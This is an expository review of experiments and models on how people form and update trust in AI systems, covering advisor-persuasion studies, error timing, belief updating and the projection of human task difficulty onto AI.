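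The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using American adults recruited online. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor had been right on either all or half of the earlier questions. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, people ended up with the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on every earlier question, compared with 55% if it had been right on half. For human advisors, the difference was only 51% to 45%.

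The human advisors were other participants rather than experts such as pharmacists, who would presumably have done better. About half of the time, the researchers assigned the advisors answers that contradicted their own. The advisors' messages were a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and some defended correct answers with invented facts, such as the claim that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. A listener could therefore learn that an advisor had been right and still think little of the advisor.

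People relied heavily on the AI from the start, though experience can add to that trust. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, when it had no track record, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems "is lost rather than gained", which is a little too strong. GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in most of those first conversations but in only half of the final ones. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%, though the size and significance of the increase depend on the baseline.

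People who already knew the subject could tell, to some extent, that the arguments for false answers were worse. From their pooled data, the researchers estimated that people who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer is in the same position as the people who were 50% sure.

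Even people who rejected a false answer learned little from it about the advisor's reliability. Participants who got no feedback rejected many of the false claims on the first four questions, but on the fifth they followed the same advisor as readily as people whose advisor had been telling the truth. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

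The percentages don't carry over to everyday use. An ordinary chatbot isn't set up to argue for a wrong answer, and when it disagrees with a layperson about physics it is usually right, so switching to its answer is often sensible. The researchers also picked hard questions. Participants got 49% of them right, no better than guessing, and even the answers they were at least 90% sure of were wrong 45% of the time. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, and they had only five short conversations with the advisor. The difference between people with and without feedback is much better supported, since it appeared twice and held under random assignment.

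### How an available answer replaces "I don't know"

A person who realizes they don't know something has a reason to look it up. A chatbot can remove that reason by supplying an answer, which makes the person less likely to discover an error. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often this happens when the answer is wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

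The researchers deliberately used wrong AI advice to rule out the explanation that people defer to AI because it is usually right. They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model is likely to make them up, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The results therefore show what people do when AI is wrong and they can't easily tell, but not how often AI misleads them.

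In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people who had no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Yet their confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

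People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These payments set the reliance threshold at 50%, so people should have declined whenever they thought an answer was more likely wrong than right. In the first of these experiments, participants with access to AI consulted it a little less often with the payments than without them (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the time, so they lost an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people who had the same incentives and no AI.

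Reminding people of the payments before every question raised the share of questions that those with AI declined to answer from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among those without it. The pattern was the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. Ten cents is a small stake, and people may well take more care over their health or savings.

Participants' confidence of 76 was far too high for this model on these questions. It may have been a fair estimate for chatbots and film trivia in general, and participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to make the model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, it would do little harm on most questions. The harm would come on the few questions the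 model gets wrong, and nothing in its answers would show which ones those are.

### What people do when they notice an error

Users do notice some errors, but their trust may not then fall toward the system's true accuracy. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that trust can also depend on when the error appears. They showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from an AI classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Most saw one error, a harmless image that the classifier flagged as dangerous. The error was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no errors. Everyone then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

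For everyone who saw an error, the classifier was right 13 times out of 14. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. The differences involving a late, severe error were significant only in the military setting. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It makes sense to react more strongly to a severe error, because the error shows how much there is to lose, which raises the reliance threshold. A stronger reaction to a late error is harder to justify, since one error in 14 is the same evidence wherever it falls.

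Participants gave their rating right after the last image, so a late error was fresh in their minds, while an early one was followed by 13 correct answers. Chatbot use has no set endpoint, and the effect of a late error may fade with further use. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant, though late and severe errors still produced the lowest trust. Participants could also spot these errors by seeing that a picture was harmless, whereas a person can't tell that a sentence about warfarin is false just by reading it.

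Earlier studies differ on whether early or late errors damage trust more. In one experiment that Freel and colleagues cite, a robot lost more trust when it failed at the end of a task than at the beginning or in the middle. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors did more harm at the beginning than at the end. An early error can spoil a first impression, while a late one is easier to remember, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task. People also sometimes keep relying on automation after it fails, as they did in an older study cited by Freel and colleagues, in which an engine monitoring system failed catastrophically in a simulation.

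Ryser and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how hallucinations, outputs that are false but sound plausible, had affected their trust. Of the 192 people who responded between December 2024 and January 2025, 187 used such systems. Among those users, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

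Someone who already expected a few errors has no reason to trust a model less after seeing one, and some respondents said they had been skeptical from the beginning. A large fall in trust may also have little to do with personal experience. Some people lost trust when they read an example of a hallucination that a researcher had chosen for the survey. One of them learned something from it that they hadn't learned in months of use, and thought at once of all the texts ChatGPT had summarized for them, which they had presumably not compared with the originals.

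Ryser and colleagues read their results as evidence that people calibrate their trust to the situation. The survey can't establish this, because it has no measure of how accurate ChatGPT was for these users. People often described a change in their standards. One participant trusted the information "100%" when an error would be harmless and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. When the stakes are higher, people should be surer of an answer before relying on it, but the answer is no more likely to be wrong. This participant, who also reported checking facts for university essays, seems to have rightly applied a higher standard when the stakes were higher, but described it as a change in trust.

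### Looking for faults on purpose

Users can look for errors instead of waiting to come across them. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to try to get a chatbot to give problematic, questionable or unfair answers, and to flag any they found. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Their trust in the chatbot rose on average, whether or not they had found any problems.

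According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, an article about the study, many participants treated a session of trick questions as an audit that the chatbot had passed. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favoritism or help with illegal acts. Developers work hard to prevent these faults, so a chatbot can pass this kind of test and still have subtler ones, such as implicit social biases. Tolsdorf says in the article that lay users lack effective ways to test a model's limits, at least at first.

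Finding no errors is some evidence that a model is reliable, so a small rise in trust is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain bias, and a 20% chance that their questions would expose it if it exists. If they find nothing, they should lower their estimate from 50% to about 44%. If they lower it further, they are overestimating their ability to find the bias.

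A rise in trust is harder to justify among people who did find faults, unless they had expected worse. The Maryland article attributes the rise to trust building so quickly in a helpful conversation that one mistake doesn't cancel it. Tolsdorf and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems. They may have looked less hard, or judged similar answers more leniently. Either way, they notice a smaller share of the errors, so finding none is weaker evidence of reliability for them than for a skeptic.

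## How people predict performance on tasks they have not tried

The woman in the example knew from experience that her chatbot wrote good emails and recipes, and she had to guess how it would do on a question about warfarin. People make guesses like this about each other all the time, such as assuming that someone who solves a calculus problem can almost certainly add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what happens when people reason this way about AI. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about how it will do on another.

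### How beliefs decide which questions a model gets

Let b(x) be the probability a person assigns to a model answering question x correctly. After the person sees the model answer a different question, x′, that probability becomes b(x | x′). It may change if both questions are about chemistry, but it will probably stay the same if x′ is about a television sitcom and x is an addition problem.

These beliefs matter because people choose which questions to hand over. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, gives every model the same questions. In everyday use, the mix of questions depends on what people think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's deployed performance as

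Σ h(x) × t(x),

where h(x) is the share of the handed-over questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One simple way to choose is to hand over every question for which b(x) is above the reliance threshold.

Under this definition, a model can answer more questions correctly than another and still do worse in use. In the paper's example, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users correctly see that A can only do arithmetic, but conclude that B can do all three. The results below assume 100 questions of each kind, a number chosen here for illustration.

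| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 100 | 200 |
| Questions users hand over | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

B may still be the better tool despite its lower accuracy, because its users get twice as many right answers. If a right answer brings a gain of G and a wrong one a loss of L, A brings 100G and B brings 200G − 100L. B is better when L is smaller than G, which means a reliance threshold below 50%. If the threshold is above 50%, people would be better off with A, the less capable model, unless they learned not to use B for single-variable calculus.

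Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal can happen with almost any pair of models in which one correctly answers every question the other does. In their proof, someone gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Nobody chooses questions that way, so the proof shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one occurs.

### What people infer from a single answer

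To find out how people generalize, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered another question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

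Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed no beliefs, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would and showed participants more of those. This gave the researchers more belief changes to study, but the full dataset contains far more of them than random pairs would produce.

Whether people changed their minds was fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on the text of the two questions to predict whether a belief would change, and reached an AUC of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A prediction based only on whether the model had answered x′ correctly reached 0.60. The test was somewhat easy because the researchers drew its pairs only from those most and least likely to change beliefs.

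Wrong answers seem to change people's beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, a fitted BERT model predicted a 0.46 probability of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These aren't counts of what people did, but the survey data had the same pattern. The difference is reasonable, because someone who expects a model to be right learns more from seeing it fail. But it makes unnoticed errors more harmful, because users tend to miss the answers most likely to correct their beliefs.

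One participant explained a prediction by writing, "This question is just math, it should know." Another lowered their expectations because the model "had a problem with an easy question", which is how one might judge a student. Such inferences failed in several cases with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. It correctly answered an economics question about how much of their income people spend, but failed a sum. It solved one soccer puzzle about who was playing where but failed another with almost the same wording. It correctly answered what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a question that asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

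### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues' best-known claim is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people expect too much of them. They tested eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, and scored each belief with the formula

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

Here b is a person's belief, after seeing one answer, that the model will then answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, where α is a weight. People therefore score well if their belief is high when the model turns out to be right and low when it turns out to be wrong.

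For every point that extra belief adds to the score when the answer is right, it subtracts α points when the answer is wrong, so α corresponds to L / G in the reliance threshold. More belief raises the expected score only if the chance of a right answer is above α / (1 + α).

The researchers then divided the average score by the highest one possible, so that results would lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right. Let B₁ be the average belief on those questions and B₀ the average belief on the ones it gets wrong. The normalized score is

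[a × B₁ + α × (1 − a) × (1 − B₀)] / [a + α × (1 − a)].

When α is very large, the terms without α hardly count. The factor α × (1 − a) then cancels, and what remains is

1 − B₀,

the average disbelief on questions the model gets wrong. The share of questions it gets wrong has dropped out. A model that fails one question in a hundred gets the same score as one that fails half of them, as long as people are equally confident about the failures.

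| Reliance threshold | Weight α | GPT-4's score | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.569 | 0.466 to 0.569 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.408 | 0.393 to 0.408 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.386 | 0.384 to 0.393 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.379 | 0.379 to 0.392 |

At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score and Alpaca the worst, but at 99% their positions were reversed. The researchers conclude that people become too optimistic about the largest models and use them for too many tasks.

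The gap of 0.013 between the best and worst models at 99% is weak evidence for that conclusion. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and are reported without margins of error. If GPT-4 failed a quarter of the questions, about 125 pairs would determine nearly all of its score at the 99% threshold. When the researchers repeated the analysis with another formula, cross-entropy, GPT-4 was again best at 50% and worst at 99%. But it was also best at 95%, where the original formula ranked it in the middle, so where the ranking reverses depends on the formula.

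The beliefs in this analysis were also estimates. BERT predicted only whether a belief would change, and the researchers filled in the new belief from survey averages. The estimates depended on the two questions and whether the model had answered x′ correctly, but not on which model it was. GPT-4 could therefore get higher estimates only by answering more x′ questions correctly. A good model could plausibly mislead people this way, since frequent right answers raise their expectations for every question, including the ones it will fail. This would happen to some extent with any model whose failures are hard to foresee.

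The most serious problem is that the score at 99% measures people's confidence on questions a model got wrong, not what they would do. The formula above implies that, on those questions, people's average confidence that the model would be right was a little over 60% for all eight models. Someone who requires 99% certainty wouldn't rely on an answer they thought 60% likely to be right. The harm also depends on how many questions a model gets wrong and how often people's confidence passes the threshold, so GPT-4 could have the worst score here and still cause the fewest harmful mistakes.

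A smaller test used people's stated beliefs. Participants judged answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or an AI had given them. Their expectations were more accurate when the answers came from people, both when they expected a right answer and when they expected a wrong one. Since participants didn't know the source, they couldn't have reasoned differently about people and AI. Apparently, one answer from a person was a better guide to that person's next answer than one answer from an AI was to the AI's next answer. The test covered only two subjects, and its human answers came from 15 people, but it supports the central idea more directly than the ranking of models does.

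### Newer models

All eight models are now several years old, and no one appears to have repeated the study directly with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers. It tested whether a right answer from a model justifies the inference people would draw from it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then recognize examples of each concept, produce their own and edit existing ones.

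The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 27% of the questions on recognizing examples wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

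Mancoridis and colleagues reason that someone who can define a haiku can also recognize and write one, so a person who saw only a model's definition would expect too much of the model. That inference is reasonable for haiku, but many students can define Pareto optimality and still fail to recognize an example. The study measured the models' consistency, not what users believed about them, so it can't establish whether anyone was misled. The models it tested are also well behind today's best.

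Better models will fail less often, but this need not make their failures easier to predict. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes this point with a bridge. The pylons are tasks a model can do, and the spans between them are tasks on which it has to interpolate, with longer spans being less safe. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is

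0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

This bridge is unsafe for someone who can tolerate an average of 6 meters, even though its average span looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, and the average length of the span underfoot to 3.4 meters. That person can now cross without knowing where the pylons are. Performance is still as uneven as before relative to its average, because the longer spans still cover 80% of the distance.

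This theory has no data on what users believe. It assumes that progress adds knowledge evenly, but developers can aim training at known weaknesses, which would shorten the longest spans first. Still, it separates two things that people easily confuse, whether a model is safe enough for their current questions and whether it is safe enough for more serious ones. A model can improve until people can safely use it without knowing where it fails, but more serious questions require shorter spans.

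### How far repeated experience moves beliefs

Each judgment in Vafa and colleagues' survey followed a single answer, while chatbot users see hundreds. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

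The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors came on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so these bids imply estimates of 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had seen success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, so a 40-point fall in observed success lowered the implied estimate by only 12 points. Some of the low bids may reflect caution, or participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write their own instructions when they used the tool.

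*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked 240 people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy across three tasks. The participants checked sentences for grammar errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task and the tasks in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

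They compared people's estimates with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Their version treats a starting belief p as if it came from S earlier answers, of which a share p were right. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

With a starting belief of 70% and S = 10, a right answer should raise the belief to 8/11, or 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. A larger S makes the belief harder to move. The researchers estimated each person's S by asking in advance what that person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

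After seeing real results, people moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula and their own earlier answers implied (a factor of 0.52, and 0.47 to 0.49 in versions that included more of the data). These were good conditions for learning because people received ground-truth feedback after every round, which chatbot users seldom get.

"Half as far" is an average that describes few individual responses well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. Among those that did, the factor was 0.95, close to the full Bayesian step. People were more likely to change an estimate when the result was further from what they expected. When results were equally surprising, they were slightly more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, which fits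 the pattern in Vafa and colleagues' survey.

The 0.95 covers only estimates that changed, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly once they pay attention. It leaves out every case in which someone should have changed their estimate and didn't. Some unchanged estimates may also hide small changes of mind, since people round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by two points. But participants who never moved the slider in all 30 rounds finished an average of 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others. They had seen equally surprising results, so they had as much reason to change their minds.

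Biswas and colleagues found that, among people equally confident in themselves, 10 points more confidence in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. Ten points more self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds. The study therefore covers how results change beliefs and how beliefs relate to delegation, which are two steps on the path from casual use to error, but participants had only small bonuses at stake, not anyone's health.

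### What carries over from one task to the next

Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an opinion about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that people carry beliefs over between unrelated tasks, but much of it may reflect differences between people, since optimists think well of the AI on both grammar and travel. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation began tasks with opinions of the AI about 8 points higher, before seeing any results.

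When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over nearly disappeared (0.4 points for every 10) and was no longer statistically significant. This comparison probably understates the carry-over because it uses only two observations per person, and anyone who started the middle task unusually high would also tend to end it high, which pushes the estimate down.

The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test of carry-over from one task to the next, because chance decided whether someone had just seen the AI do well or badly. For every 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, people's starting belief for the next one was 0.9 points higher. Starting belief was therefore about 5 points higher after pictures (90% right) than after grammar (30%). Carry-over seems to occur, but it is small. This test still can't fully separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from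 that of the task, because the AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures.

A system that does well on one task is often well made in general, so a person who doesn't know how its abilities are related has some reason to adjust their expectations a little for the next task. Biswas and colleagues' assumption that a rational person would start each task afresh is therefore too strict. A 5-point adjustment after a 60-point difference in accuracy looks modest. It would be a mistake to keep the first impression after seeing evidence from the new task, and slow updating within tasks makes this mistake more likely.

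Experience with one task can also make people trust an AI too little on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, had people write charity advertisements in English and Spanish with an AI assistant that was weaker in Spanish. Those who wrote in Spanish first later used the assistant less in English. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which an AI made a systematic error in one of two unrelated prediction tasks. People also became less willing to delegate the other task to it, even though its predictions there were still the best possible.

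Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI's help. People could judge the AI's answers about the familiar things, and their trust in it on the unfamiliar ones depended on how well it had done on those. In the same way, good emails and recipes may shape what the woman expects of an answer about warfarin.

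## Why people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard

ChatGPT once passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". People would assume that anyone who passed the course could count the letters in a word. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use "human projection" to mean the assumption that whatever predicts human performance, such as how hard people find a task, also predicts AI performance. Vafa and colleagues recorded what people infer from a single answer, and projection is one explanation for those inferences.

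Projecting human difficulty onto AI can lead people to trust it too much or too little. If the woman taking warfarin has heard that chatbots pass medical exams, she may conclude that one can safely answer her much simpler question. Someone who has heard that chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" may decide that they are useless.

### One ability and one scale of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a two-part model. The first part describes how people judge each other. In it, people assume that a person has a single level of ability in a subject, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The standard statistical models for scoring school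 tests are based on the same assumptions.

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong people solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak people solve 70% and 20%. With these invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following results after a single problem.

| What the stranger does | Chance that the stranger is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |
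| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |

The second part of the model is the projection itself. People know roughly what other people find hard, but not what an AI finds hard, so they mix the two:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty.

Here λ is the degree of projection. At 0, a person judges how hard tasks are for the AI without relying on how hard they are for people, and at 1, they assume that the difficulty is exactly the same. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by supposing that people first guess that a task is as hard for the AI as for humans, then adjust that guess as they get noisy information about the AI. The noisier the information, the closer λ is to 1. So a newcomer should project more than an expert, and may be rational to do so.

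Chatting with an AI probably contributes to this expectation. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* argues that a chat window encourages people to reason about a machine as they would about another person, and so to judge it by human standards.

The model makes two predictions. Before seeing any results, people should expect an AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. After seeing one result, their expectation for any other task t should depend on whether that result came from a human-easy or a human-hard task:

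P(success on t | solved an easy task) < P(success on t | solved a hard task)

P(success on t | failed an easy task) < P(success on t | failed a hard task).

### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The adults got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. The adults' success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to about 21% on the hardest tenth. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, and its success had no significant correlation with human difficulty.

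People expected ChatGPT's success rate to drop more from easy problems to hard ones than it actually did. In the next experiment, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 made the same estimate for a randomly chosen person. The average estimates were 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for the person. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, which was too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones.

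People's estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, while their estimates for a person fell by nearly 7. People may project only part of human difficulty onto AI, or they may project all of it but think that machines are good at mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because, among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person, estimates fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

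The researchers also gave the problems to two other models. GPT-4 rarely failed, and did at most slightly worse on harder problems. But the success rate of Google's Bard fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, almost exactly the drop people expected of ChatGPT. Participants would have overestimated Bard's overall accuracy but been right about which problems it was more likely to get wrong. Whether projection misleads people depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They point out that someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about an AI one task at a time might end up with more accurate beliefs but take longer to reach them.

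To test the second prediction, they asked participants about one of ten very hard problems, showed them ChatGPT succeeding or failing at a different problem, and asked again. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

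The researchers acknowledge that similarity could also explain the larger of these effects. Participants always had to predict the result on a hard problem, so they may have learned more from another hard problem just because it was similar. Similarity can't explain the smaller effect, because it would have made the hard failure more informative than the easy one. The result for failures is therefore better evidence of projection, even though the effect is smaller.

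Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge an AI more harshly for mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, but their results didn't support this. They cite an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people did rate a model as less accurate when it made errors on tasks labeled "easy". Mistakes on easy tasks seem to count against an AI in some settings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

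### Why projection pushes people to all or nothing

People who project human difficulty onto AI may also divide work badly between themselves and an AI. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to an AI or a random person, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Half the problems were easy (people solve 78% of them) and half were hard (people solve 23%). The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then made a single decision about who should do ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus.

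| Ten easy problems | Ten hard problems | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| People | People | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI | People | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |

The best choice is to give the AI only the hard problems, but someone who fully expects AI to find hard what people find hard can't settle on that choice. They see the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, where people solve 23%, and conclude that it is more able than people. Because they assume there is only one kind of ability, they expect it to be better at the easy problems too, and hand those over as well. If they start by giving the AI only easy problems, they see it solve 66% where people solve 78%, conclude that it is less able than people, and stop using it altogether.

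Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection no such split is stable. Their proof uses the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a state in which a person's choice is the best one given their belief, and the belief fits the results of that choice as well as their mistaken model allows. Using no AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it sees nothing that could change their mind. Using AI for everything is stable if its results on both kinds of task, taken together, suggest more ability than people have. This can be true even if AI does worse than people on one kind of task, and a person who believes in a single ability will attribute the weaker results to bad luck.

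In the model, people at first reject an improving AI that could already help them with some tasks, because it fails at others they find easy. Once it has improved enough for them to adopt it, they also use it for tasks that people still do better.

In the experiment, using AI for everything lost only 1.2 successes out of 14.4, while refusing AI lost 4.3. But the extra errors from using AI for everything were all on easy problems, which people are least likely to check. If a wrong answer on an easy task did serious harm, as a wrong dose of a common drug can, the same choice could be much worse.

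The researchers expected people to project less if the AI seemed less human. Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box" that gave the same results without any human features. In the final decision, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best split, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

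These groups are small, and the second result appeared only when the researchers repeated the experiment with clearer labels. People in an earlier sample of 309 also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they weren't more likely to choose the best split. The researchers concluded that many of them had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they switched to the labels "grade school" and "high school", which was a reasonable fix.

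It is also unclear how much of the effect came from projection. After 60 problems, people in the Morgan group put the AI's success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, down from 89% and 79% at the start. On average, then, they had learned that the problems humans find hard were no harder for the AI. They put people's success rate on easy problems at 72%, so giving the AI every problem must have looked almost as good to them as the best split, in which people did the easy problems and the AI did the hard ones. The black-box group put the AI at 61% on easy problems and people at 69%, so they had a clear reason to give those problems to people. The black box may have improved decisions partly by making people think less of the AI in general. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the effect persisted when they controlled for people's opinions at the start, but people made the decision at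 the end, after their opinions had changed.

One result from the earlier sample does support their explanation. Even at the end, people who thought well of Morgan on easy problems tended to think well of it on hard ones, as they would if they believed that both depended on a single ability. By then, this correlation had disappeared in the black-box group.

### Odd mistakes by a parenting chatbot

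Projection can also drive people away from a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. At the time, Dewey responded to each question with the closest match from a set of prepared answers that people had checked, so its typical mistake was to give a good answer to a different question from the one asked.

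A person might make some of these mistakes. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake. The researchers picked five such pairs of answers from real conversations. Parents rated both answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other.

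They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents five conversations each. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained either reasonable mistakes or odd ones. Both kinds lowered people's trust, but odd mistakes lowered it 75% more, and lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones.

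Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence.

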